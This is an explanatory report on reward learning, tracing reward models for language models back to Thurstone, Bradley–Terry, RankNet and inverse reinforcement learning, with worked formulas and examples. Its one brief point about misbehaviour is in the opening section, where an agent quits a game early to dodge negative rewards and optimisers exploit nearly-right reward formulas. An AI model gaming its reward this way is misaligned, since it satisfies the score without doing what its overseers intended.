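# Reward models for large language models compared with earlier reward learning

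## Reward functions and the five choices in learning one

A reward model is a function, learned from data, that scores a piece of behaviour, with higher numbers for better behaviour. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit reward models to human judgements and then use the scores to train other models. The idea of learning a reward from people is older. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour, usually a person's demonstrations of a task. Preference-based reinforcement learning infers one from comparisons, in which a person says which of two attempts is better. The versions of these two approaches that predate language models make up most of classical reward learning.

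Reward models for language models are mostly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) outlines the process, which starts with a language model that can already follow requests. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

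### A thermostat and its reward

Lambert's example of a thermostat that tries to hold a room at 70°F illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the situation in which the thermostat acts, here the current temperature. The actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "on below 70°F, otherwise off". A policy can also assign a probability to each action. After each action, the room warms or cools according to physics the thermostat doesn't control, which produces a new state. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and an unbroken piece of one is a segment. The reward function gives a number at each step, which in Lambert's example is 1 when the temperature is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise.

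Suppose the room starts at 65°F and the heater adds two degrees per step. Over four steps the temperatures are 65, 67, 69 and 71, so the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their sum, 2, is the return of that trajectory. Many algorithms count later rewards for less, by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

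Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $T$ its number of steps, and $r(s_t, a_t)$ the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same four steps have a return of 0.81 + 0.73, or 1.54. Reinforcement learning is a trial-and-error search for a policy with the highest possible expected return.

This one-line reward function leaves out the gas bill. It also gives full reward to a heater that clicks on and off all night, as long as the temperature stays in range. The householder would notice the clicking on the first night, although she had never thought to write a rule against it.

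The same problem is worse in larger tasks. For a simulated walking figure, a common test task, designers add up a bonus for staying upright, a bonus for moving forward and a penalty for effort (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Nobody has a comparable formula for a household robot or a car in city traffic, two cases raised in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). A formula that is nearly right can also be dangerous, because the learning algorithm finds whatever behavior scores well under it. The survey also describes an agent that quits a game early to avoid the negative rewards of playing on.

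People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not have specified. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They note that this can fail when the whole output is "yes" or "no", because checking the answer may be as hard as working it out, though asking for an explanation as well usually makes checking easier again. Learning from comparisons depends heavily on this assumption, much more than learning from demonstrations, which requires somebody who can do the task.

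### Two neighbours: imitation and value functions

Imitation starts from the same demonstrations as inverse reinforcement learning, which is why the two are easy to mix up. Its simplest version, behaviour cloning, takes recorded pairs of state and action and looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D} \, \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $D$ is the set of recordings and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. No reward appears anywhere in this. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, draw the line at exactly this point. Both approaches face a decision process whose reward function is missing (they count text generation as one), but only inverse reinforcement learning fills the gap with a learned reward.

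Copying behaviour and learning a reward lead to different results when circumstances change. Suppose the householder always switched the heater on by hand below 70°F, and a thermostat learned to copy her. She then buys a stronger heater that adds five degrees per step. The copied rule still turns the heater on at 69°F, which takes the room to 74°F. If the thermostat had instead inferred her reward (for staying between 68 and 72°F), it could search again with the new heater and find a policy that waits longer before turning it on. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. They say this has practical benefits: people need not comment on every action during training, a better learning algorithm can replace the old one without new judgements, and when the agent misbehaves, an engineer can ask whether the fault is in the reward or the policy.

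RLHF uses both imitation and reward learning. The language model typically learns to answer requests by imitating example answers, and reward learning follows.

A value function is a different sort of thing, a prediction. It gives the return to expect from a state onwards if the agent keeps following a particular policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

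with later actions drawn from $\pi$. Return to the weaker heater, with four steps to go, no discounting and the room at 65°F. The reward at that moment is 0, because the room is cold. The value is 2, because two good steps lie ahead. Under a policy that leaves the heater off, the value falls to 0, while the reward function stays exactly as it was. So a value function depends on the policy and on the physics of the room. A reward function states what counts as good whichever policy the agent follows.

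Reward models and value functions are easier to confuse in language models, because both can be neural networks with nearly identical structures that take in text and output numbers, and one RLHF run may use both. Lambert distinguishes them by what they predict and where their training targets come from. The standard reward model gives one score for a finished answer and learns to do this from comparisons. The value function gives a number at every token (a word or piece of a word). Its targets usually come from the current policy's own answers, so they shift as the policy changes. The value function depends on the reward model, but the reward model does not depend on the value function. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes reward models as the basis for computing value functions.

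### What the parameters act on

Many classical reward functions were parameterised, meaning that they contained numbers that learning could adjust. The term therefore doesn't distinguish modern reward models from earlier ones, though descriptions of modern models often use it as if it did.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate the classical kind with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. The reward has three features, that is, measured properties of a trajectory: whether the robot goes on the rug, whether it gets the rug dirty, and whether it reaches the goal. The reward is a weighted sum of these,

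$$r(\tau) = w_1 f_{\text{rug}}(\tau) + w_2 f_{\text{dirt}}(\tau) + w_3 f_{\text{goal}}(\tau),$$

and the three weights $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3$ are the parameters. Take each feature as 1 for yes and 0 for no. With weights of −1, −3 and 10, to make up some numbers, a clean path across the rug to the goal scores 9 and a path around it scores 10.

Suppose a person prefers the path around the rug to the clean path across it. Both paths reach the goal and neither leaves dirt, so those two terms cancel, leaving the condition $w_1 \le 0$. This comparison halves the space of possible weights but does not constrain the weight on reaching the goal.

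A neural reward model has parameters too, but they act on raw input, such as the tokens of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and there may be billions of them. Its last step can look surprisingly classical. In the design that Lambert gives as the default, the network turns the text into a long list of numbers, and a final linear layer takes a weighted sum of that list:

$$r(x, y; \varphi) = w \cdot h(x, y; \theta), \qquad \varphi = (w, \theta)$$

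(leaving out a constant). The reward is still a weighted sum of features, but the features now come from the network instead of a person. The person who chose "on the rug" and "dirt" could say what each meant, whereas an entry in the list $h$ need not correspond to anything that has a name. The network computes $h$ using its own parameters $\theta$, which usually change during training along with $w$.

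Kaufmann and colleagues note that a linear reward requires good features that are known in advance. If the designer of the rug robot doesn't include a feature for the cat, no number of comparisons will produce a weight for it. A network can pick up properties that nobody thought to list, but these can include ones that only happened to accompany the preferred behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues also mention methods that use neither form, such as decision trees, which a person can read, and Gaussian processes, which put a probability distribution over whole functions instead of over a fixed list of weights.

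### The five choices

Learning a reward function from people requires five choices: what evidence to collect, what to assume about how people choose, what form the function takes, what unit of behaviour it scores, and how to use the result and keep it up to date. This report compares classical reward learning with the reward models of language models by these choices, since two methods can share some and differ on others.

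Yu and colleagues sort the field differently, by whether a reward comes from people or an AI system, whether it serves the task or the agent's own curiosity, and what kind of feedback it draws on. Their scheme works well for a broad survey, but it groups a simulated robot trained on comparisons of short clips with a chatbot trained on comparisons of whole answers. Those two differ mainly in form, unit and use.

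Besides giving demonstrations and comparisons, a person can provide evidence by rating a single attempt, pushing a robot's arm to a better position, or switching the machine off. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the drawbacks of each. A person rating one attempt at a time has to keep the ratings consistent with nothing to compare each attempt against. A comparison provides a reference point, but each answer gives little information. A demonstration can give far more. In the rug example, a single demonstration shows that the goal is good and that both the rug and the dirt are bad. But demonstrating takes skill, and people don't always demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

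None of this evidence leads to a reward without an assumption about human choice. Jeon and colleagues show that one assumption can cover nearly all of it. They treat each piece of evidence as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$, made by a person who is approximately rational:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(\tau_c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(\tau_{c'}))}$$

Here $\tau_c$ is the trajectory that option $c$ stands for, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The person chooses at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost always picks the best option when $\beta$ is large. With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption for comparisons.

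The off switch is the clearest example. The person can press it or do nothing. Pressing it stands for the trajectory in which the robot stops and stays put, and doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was about to carry out. Pressing the switch is therefore a comparison that favors stopping over the robot's planned trajectory. The weakness of this approach is that the set $C$ is not always known. Both options are visible in a comparison, but in a demonstration $C$ contains all the trajectories the person might have performed. Nobody observes these, and a wrong guess about them can lead to a wrong reward.

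The form of the reward function is a separate choice from the assumption about people. The formula above works with any function $r$ that outputs numbers, whether a sum of three features or a network with billions of weights, so a researcher can change the form without changing the assumption.

The unit of behaviour that the person judges can differ from the unit that the reward function scores, though the two are often confused. For example, a householder may say that Tuesday evening was more comfortable than Monday evening, while the reward function scores single steps and the return is the sum of those scores. The learning method then has to work out which steps made Tuesday better. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a trade-off in which longer stretches of behaviour give the person more context but make it harder to assign credit to individual steps, whereas step-by-step judgements are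 easy to learn from but tedious to give. The standard reward model for language models doesn't need to sum scores over steps, because the person judges a whole response and the model gives that response one score.

The last two choices are how to use the learned reward and whether to update it. The reward can drive reinforcement learning, or it can be used to pick the best of several candidate answers for a language model to imitate. Lambert explains that developers using RLHF commonly add a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. They may keep the reward model fixed, whereas the general algorithm that Kaufmann and colleagues give alternates between asking people about recent behaviour, refitting the reward, and training the policy further. Refitting lets the reward reflect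 the policy's current behaviour, but it also changes the objective during training. A fixed reward is simpler, but the policy may start to behave in ways unlike anything people judged. In either case, the reward model is fitted to predict which option a person will prefer, while the policy is trained to get the highest score. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch can produce poor policies.

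## Scoring by paired comparison, 1927 to 2005

The Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models for language models assume, grew out of attempts to measure qualities that have no unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or the taste of roast pork.

### Measuring qualities that have no unit

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted scales for handwriting specimens, children's drawings and opinions on public issues. He started from the fact that an observer who sees the same two specimens twice may give different answers. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes varies from one occasion to the next, and he defined his scale so that these impressions form a normal distribution. The mean is the specimen's score $S$, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how much the impression varies. The observer picks whichever specimen makes the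 stronger impression at that moment. This gives

$$S_1 - S_2 = z_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

where $z_{12}$ is the point on the standard normal curve that has below it the share of judgements favouring specimen 1. The correlation $\rho$ is there because a judge in a generous mood may overrate both specimens at once. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, all the spreads are equal and $\rho$ is zero, so the square root becomes a constant. He warned against assuming equal spreads without testing for them.

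None of this requires a right answer. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone pointed out that his proportions count similar judgements, not correct ones.

Food scientists had practical reasons to prefer comparisons to ratings. The scores tasters give can depend on which other samples are present. *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (Bradley, 1953) quotes two researchers who called this a "rubber yardstick" after seeing tasters give two samples very different scores, but closer scores when a third, better sample was present. Tasters also tire, so it helps to give them only two samples at a time.

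The formula that now carries the names of Bradley and Terry first appeared in a paper about chess. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 wanted to rate players from tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it in 1952 while working on taste tests. They gave each item $i$ a positive "worth" $\pi_i$ and assumed

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

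where $i \succ j$ means that the judge prefers $i$ to $j$. One of their examples has two judges comparing roasts from pigs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in only one of its ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven of ten. Pooling their answers made the three diets look much the same, an early sign of trouble with raters who disagree.

The formula can also predict results for pairs that were never compared. Bradley's review includes a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, but none between versions 3 and 4. The fitted worths of those two versions are 0.229 and 0.143, so the model predicts that 62% of tasters would choose version 3 over version 4. Bradley checked the model against one with a separate probability for every pair and found no reason to doubt it, though this check could not cover the missing pair.

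Duncan Luce and Daniel McFadden extended the idea from pairs to larger sets of options. Luce, a mathematical psychologist, was looking for general laws of individual choice. His 1959 choice axiom implies that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer, so the probability of choosing an option is its worth divided by the total worth of the set. McFadden, an economist, wanted to predict decisions such as whether a commuter drives or takes the bus. McFadden (1972), *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper published in 1974, uses what economists call random utility. The commuter always picks the option with the highest utility, but the analyst sees only part of that utility, such as the fare and the travel time, and treats the rest as random.

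### From noisy scores to a logistic curve

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from random utility if a person comparing A and B perceives $r_A + \varepsilon_A$ and $r_B + \varepsilon_B$, where the $r$'s are fixed scores and the $\varepsilon$'s are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. This distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, for which $P(\varepsilon \le t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$.

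Write $d = r_A - r_B$. The person prefers A whenever $\varepsilon_B < \varepsilon_A + d$. If $\varepsilon_A$ happens to equal $t$, this has probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+d)})$. Averaging over $t$, which has density $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$, gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})\,\exp(-e^{-t}e^{-d})\,dt$$

and substituting $u = e^{-t}$ turns this into

$$P(A \succ B) = \int_0^\infty e^{-u(1+e^{-d})}\,du = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} = \sigma(d)$$

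From here on, $\sigma$ written with brackets is the logistic function, not a standard deviation. Setting $\pi = e^{r}$ gives Bradley and Terry's version. The same calculation with more than two options gives Luce's rule, which is the previous section's formula for approximately rational choice with $\beta = 1$.

Suppose that people prefer A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 75 of 100. Inverting the logistic function gives the gap between A and B:

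$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

The gap between B and C is the same. If C's score is 0, then B's is 1.10 and A's is 2.20. The gap between A and C is $2\ln 3 = \ln 9$, which means odds of nine to one, so the model predicts that people will prefer A to C 90% of the time.

The scores 100, 101.10 and 102.20 would give the same predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. A score of 2.20 is therefore meaningful only relative to the other scores. Bradley and Terry fixed the scale by requiring the worths to sum to 1, which makes them 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13 here.

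If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model, which uses a logistic curve, predicts that A beats C 90% of the time. Thurstone's Case V, which assumes normal noise, predicts 91%. Telling the two predictions apart would take nearly 3,000 comparisons of A with C, even if both 75% figures were exact. Bradley reports that the two models also give very similar results in practice. Researchers who use the logistic curve do so mostly because it is easier to work with.

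The noise can come from more than one source. In Thurstone's basic case, one observer's judgments of the same pair vary. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes raters who are each consistent but have different biases, so the randomness comes from which rater gets the pair. With the right distribution of biases, both descriptions give the same formula. If each pair goes to one rater once, no one can tell from the data which description is true.

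### When one score is not enough

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each item has a single score and that the noise has the same spread for every pair. These assumptions imply stochastic transitivity. In the weak form, if people prefer A to B at least half the time, and B to C at least half the time, then they prefer A to C at least half the time. In the strong form, under the same conditions, they prefer A to C at least as often as the larger of the other two proportions. For example, if people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the model predicts that they prefer A to C 90% of the time, which satisfies the strong form.

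A simple example breaks the strong form. Suppose people split evenly between two good answers to the same question, A and B, and A′ is A with a typo fixed. If 99 people in 100 prefer A′ to A, Bradley–Terry scores A′ higher by $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. Since A and B have equal scores, the model must predict that 99% of people will also prefer A′ to B. But most people who preferred B to A will still prefer B to A′. Thurstone's full equation can handle this because it includes the correlation between impressions, which Bradley–Terry leaves out. The impressions of A and A′ are almost perfectly correlated, so a tiny difference in score is enough to make nearly everyone prefer A′ to A.

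Economists ran into the same problem with Luce's rule. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called its assumption about irrelevant alternatives "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model that allows for correlation.

Unequal noise can be harder to notice. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone describes three hypothetical specimens, A, B and C. The standard deviation of judges' impressions is one and a half times as large for B as for A, and one and a half times as large for C as for B. He places B one of A's standard deviations above A, and C one of B's standard deviations above B, so the second gap is one and a half times the first. Judges nevertheless prefer B to A as often as they prefer C to B, 71% of the time. An analyst using Case V, which assumes equal noise, would therefore report two equal gaps. Comparing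 A with C would hardly reveal the mistake, since Case V predicts that judges would prefer C 86.6% of the time, and Thurstone's equation with the unequal noise gives 84.5%.

Preferences can also be circular, with most people choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Giving each item a single score cannot reproduce such a cycle. Bradley found that the model usually fitted his food and consumer data well. Where it failed, one or more of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and judges may have based their choices on it whenever it was present.

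### From a table of scores to a function

The methods described so far produce a table with one score for each item. Such a table is enough to rank chess players, or the models on a chatbot leaderboard that Sun and colleagues describe. People had compared the leaderboard's 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model.

A reward model cannot rely on a table of separate scores for each item. Its items are individual responses, and each response typically appears in only one comparison in the training data, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons. The number of comparisons needed to estimate $N$ separate scores grows at least as fast as $N \log N$. With one comparison per response, the best-fitting table would give every winner an infinitely higher score than its loser. It would also have no score for a response that nobody had judged,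 which is the kind a language model writes during training.

Statisticians had already dealt with this for sports teams and consumer products. In 1973 Springall replaced the separate scores with a formula. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Bradley Terry model*, gives it, the logarithm of an item's worth is a weighted sum of its measured properties:

$$r_i = \log \pi_i = \sum_k \beta_k x_{ik}, \qquad P(i \succ j) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \beta_k (x_{ik} - x_{jk})\Big)$$

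Here $x_{ik}$ is property $k$ of item $i$, and the weights $\beta_k$ are estimated from the data. This is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two items' properties. A new team whose properties are known has a score before its first match, and every comparison helps to estimate the same few weights. Springall's score has the same form as the linear reward in the previous section's example of the robot and the rug.

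RankNet put a neural network in place of the weighted sum. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, built it at Microsoft to order the results of a web search engine. The network takes one document at a time, described by 569 features of the document and the query, and outputs a number. Training runs it on two documents returned for the same query and takes the difference of the outputs, $o_{ij} = f(x_i) - f(x_j)$. The logistic function turns this into a probability $P_{ij} = \sigma(o_{ij})$ that document $i$ should rank higher, and the loss is

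$$C_{ij} = -\bar P_{ij} \log P_{ij} - (1 - \bar P_{ij}) \log (1 - P_{ij})$$

where $\bar P_{ij}$ is the target probability. If the data simply show that $i$ should rank higher, the target is 1, the second term vanishes, and what remains is $-\log \sigma(f(x_i) - f(x_j))$. The standard loss for a language-model reward model, with $y_w$ for the response that the rater preferred and $y_l$ for the other, is

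$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w; \varphi) - r(x, y_l; \varphi)\big)$$

| Term | RankNet | Reward model for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared context | A search query | A prompt $x$ |
| Items in a pair | Two documents returned for that query | Two responses to that prompt |
| Scoring function | A network with 10 hidden units, acting on 569 chosen features | A pretrained language model with a new output, acting on tokens |
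| What enters the loss | The difference of two scores | The difference of two scores |
| Link to probability | Logistic function | Logistic function |
| Target | Any value from 0 to 1, in practice almost always 1 | Usually 1 |
| Origin of the label | Two separate relevance ratings, turned into an order | A direct comparison |

The loss is the same, and the main differences are the scoring function and the evidence. Later researchers applied this loss to short video clips and then to text. In both columns, each comparison stays within one query or prompt, so the arbitrary constant can differ from one query or prompt to the next.

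The loss also gives more weight in training to pairs that the network misorders or is unsure about. When the target is 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has size $1 - P_{ij}$. This is 0.5 for a pair that the network scores equally and 0.1 for one that it orders correctly with 90% confidence. For a badly misordered pair, the size is close to 1 but never more, so Burges and colleagues expected the loss to cope with wrong labels better than a squared error would.

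RankNet was trained on about 3.5 million pairs from 11,336 queries and scored from 0 to 1 on how well it put highly rated documents near the top. It scored 0.488 with a hidden layer and 0.477 without one, as a simple weighted sum. The best competing method scored 0.460, so the linear version already achieved most of the gain. The difference between the two versions of RankNet was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The reason may be that a more flexible function helps if it can learn the pattern in the data. In tests on artificial data, a hidden layer raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 90.1% to 97.7% when a random neural network had produced the true ranking, but only from 69.0% to 69.3% when a random polynomial had produced it.

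### Whether the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that the proper ancestor of the reward model is Springall's regression, not the leaderboard kind of Bradley–Terry. Their supporting theorem assumes that every response has a fixed embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text, and that the true reward is a smooth function of it. Under these assumptions, a neural network trained on enough comparisons recovers the true differences in reward. The theorem covers only the part of a reward model that takes the embedding as input, but developers usually also train the language model that produces the embedding.

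They then ask whether recovering the differences is necessary. Their weaker requirement, order consistency, is that the learned reward $\hat r$ puts any two responses in the same order as the true reward $r$:

$$(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)(r_1 - r_2) > 0$$

Bradley–Terry training has this goal, and so does a simpler method. The simpler method splits the pairs, labels each response "won" or "lost", trains an ordinary classifier on the individual responses, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the score.

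The experiments comparing these methods took more than 12,000 runs. They used three language models, with and without fine-tuning on example answers, and two public sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models simulated human raters. To imitate human error, the simulated rater chose the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two true scores. Varying $\beta$ produced between 5% and 38% wrong labels. Each learned reward then selected the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and the simulated rater scored the selected responses.

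The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry, and their performance fell less as the labels got worse. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Its disadvantage with noisy labels is somewhat surprising because the simulated raters made errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so incorrect assumptions about the raters can't explain it.

But picking the best of 500 responses uses only the order of their scores. Doubling every score, or squaring them all if they are positive, leaves the same response on top, so the test could not show any harm from getting the differences between scores wrong. Sun and colleagues chose it partly because reinforcement learning would have meant training a separate language model for each of the 12,000 set-ups. They argue more broadly than the test allows that changing the scores while keeping their order does not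 affect the results of optimisation. Their examples are this kind of selection and contextual bandits, in which an agent makes a single choice in each situation and receives a reward for it.

That argument fails for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of the differences matters. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, show that the best policy under such a penalty is

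$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose that two responses are the only possible ones, the reference model finds them equally likely, and their scores differ by $\ln 3$. With $\lambda = 1$, the trained policy gives the better one 75% of the time. If all the scores double, the order is the same but the figure is 90%.

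Differences between scores matter even without the penalty, because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt, and an update that helps with one prompt may hurt another. If an update raises the score on one prompt from 0 to 1 and lowers it on another from 3 to 2.5, the total rises by 0.5, so training favours the update. Squaring the scores would keep their order, but the total would then fall by 1.75, and training would no longer favour the update.

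This is a good reason to want correct differences, but Bradley–Terry doesn't necessarily supply them. Its differences measure how reliably people choose one response over another, which need not match how much better that response is. The answer with the corrected typo scored 4.6 above the original because almost everybody notices a typo. If the two answers were equally likely under the reference model, then with $\lambda = 1$ this difference makes the policy 99 times as likely to give the corrected version, however little the typo mattered.

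The two aims also call for different data. Sun and colleagues got better results by asking the simulated rater to compare responses to different prompts, especially where the two responses to a single prompt were about equally good. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so the rater orders them correctly more often. But their theorem works best with closely matched pairs, because a 75–25 split fixes the gap at $\ln 3$, while a unanimous verdict shows only that the gap is large.

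## Inverse reinforcement learning with hand-chosen features, 1998 to 2010

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what people do, whereas comparison models learn from people's answers to questions. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem as working out what reward function an agent is optimising, given records of its behaviour over time and in a variety of circumstances, records of what it senses, and a model of its environment.

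Engineers and economists already had versions of this question. Rudolf Kalman posed the problem of inverse optimal control in 1964 and solved a simple case, according to lecture slides from McGill (2024). In 1987 John Rust estimated the costs behind a bus company's decisions about when to replace engines. The main difficulty is that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not single out one reward function. Russell had observed this, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

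### Rewards that make a policy optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts with an idealised case in which the observer knows the agent's whole policy and that it is optimal. There are finitely many states, and the reward depends only on the state, so it is a list $R$ with one number per state. For each action $a$, a table $P_a$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. To keep the notation short, $a_1$ stands for whatever action the agent takes in each state.

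The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next, so $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$. Solving for $V$ gives $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to better states. The proof in the lecture slides of Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, takes a few lines, because the reward of the current state is the same whichever action the agent takes and so drops out. What remains is $P_{a_1}V \ge P_aV$, or

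$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

for every other action $a$ and in every state.

As an example, a cat chooses at each step whether to be in the kitchen or the hall next, and it always chooses the kitchen. For this cat, the condition reduces to $R_{\text{kitchen}} \ge R_{\text{hall}}$. Rewards of 10 for the kitchen and −3 for the hall satisfy it, as do 5 for both or 0 for both. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a return of zero and is therefore optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with anything the cat might do, including always choosing the hall.

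Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and treated it as the key issue in all their algorithms. Their remedy was to choose, from the rewards that satisfy the condition, the one that makes the agent's action stand out most from the next-best action. They also penalised large rewards:

$$\max_R \; \sum_s \min_{a \ne a_1} \Big[(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s))(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R\Big] \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

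where $P_a(s)$ is the row of the table for state $s$, $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, and no reward may exceed $R_{\max}$ in absolute value. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

For the cat, the quantity to maximise is $2(R_{\text{kitchen}} - R_{\text{hall}})$ minus the penalty. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\lambda$ below 2, the solution is 1 for the kitchen and −1 for the hall. With $\lambda$ above 2, both rewards are zero again. A cat that loathed the hall and a cat that very slightly preferred the kitchen would get the same rewards, because the cat's behaviour determines only which room has the higher reward, while the bound and the penalty determine the values.

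Ng and Russell's second algorithm replaces the list of rewards with a weighted sum of features, for problems with too many states to list. The third works from a finite set of recorded trajectories, so the observer doesn't need to know the whole policy. Ng and Russell tried the algorithms on small problems. Shaz-5's public reimplementation, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, includes one of these, a five-by-five grid in which an agent walks from one corner to the opposite one, with a 30% chance of moving in a random direction at each step.

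### Matching the expert without recovering the reward

Getting a machine to do a task may not require the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004) built a method on this idea in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their main example was driving, where a person trades off distance to the car in front, choice of lane, speed and much else. Although they could drive, they did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. Engineers they had talked to usually adjusted rewards by hand until the behaviour looked right. Replaying an expert's recorded route would not work, because the traffic is different every time.

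They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot f(s)$, with every feature between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights summing to at most 1. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\right] = w \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t)\right] = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

The list $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations: how much of each feature it accumulates on average, counting later steps for less. Two shopping baskets with the same contents cost the same at any prices. In the same way, two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected return under any weights. If the match is only approximate, with a distance of at most $\epsilon$ between the policy's list and the expert's list $\mu_E$, then

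$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \;\le\; \epsilon$$

This holds for every permitted $w$, including the expert's own weights. The learner therefore does almost as well as the expert when both are scored with those weights, even though the weights remain unknown.

Abbeel and Ng search for such a policy with a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
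2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. Stop if that margin is $\epsilon$ or less.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
4. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

When the loop stops, some mixture of the policies in the collection matches the expert, though no single policy may do so. The learner follows a mixture by drawing one policy at random at the start of each run and keeping to it, so it can match the expert's averages while behaving quite differently. For example, the expert might change lanes every minute, while the learner picks a lane at random before setting off and stays in it for the whole journey. Their average time in each lane could be nearly the same, and the two count as equally good under the guarantee unless the designer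 included a feature for changing lanes. Abbeel and Ng do show that when the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the features, the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest error in that approximation.

They also proved a bound on how many demonstrations are enough. For $k$ features and a failure probability of at most $\delta$, it is

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

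The number of demonstrations required depends on the number of features, not the number of states, which makes large problems feasible. But the bound is very conservative. With 15 features, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 1$ (on returns that can't exceed 10), it is about 19,000 demonstrations.

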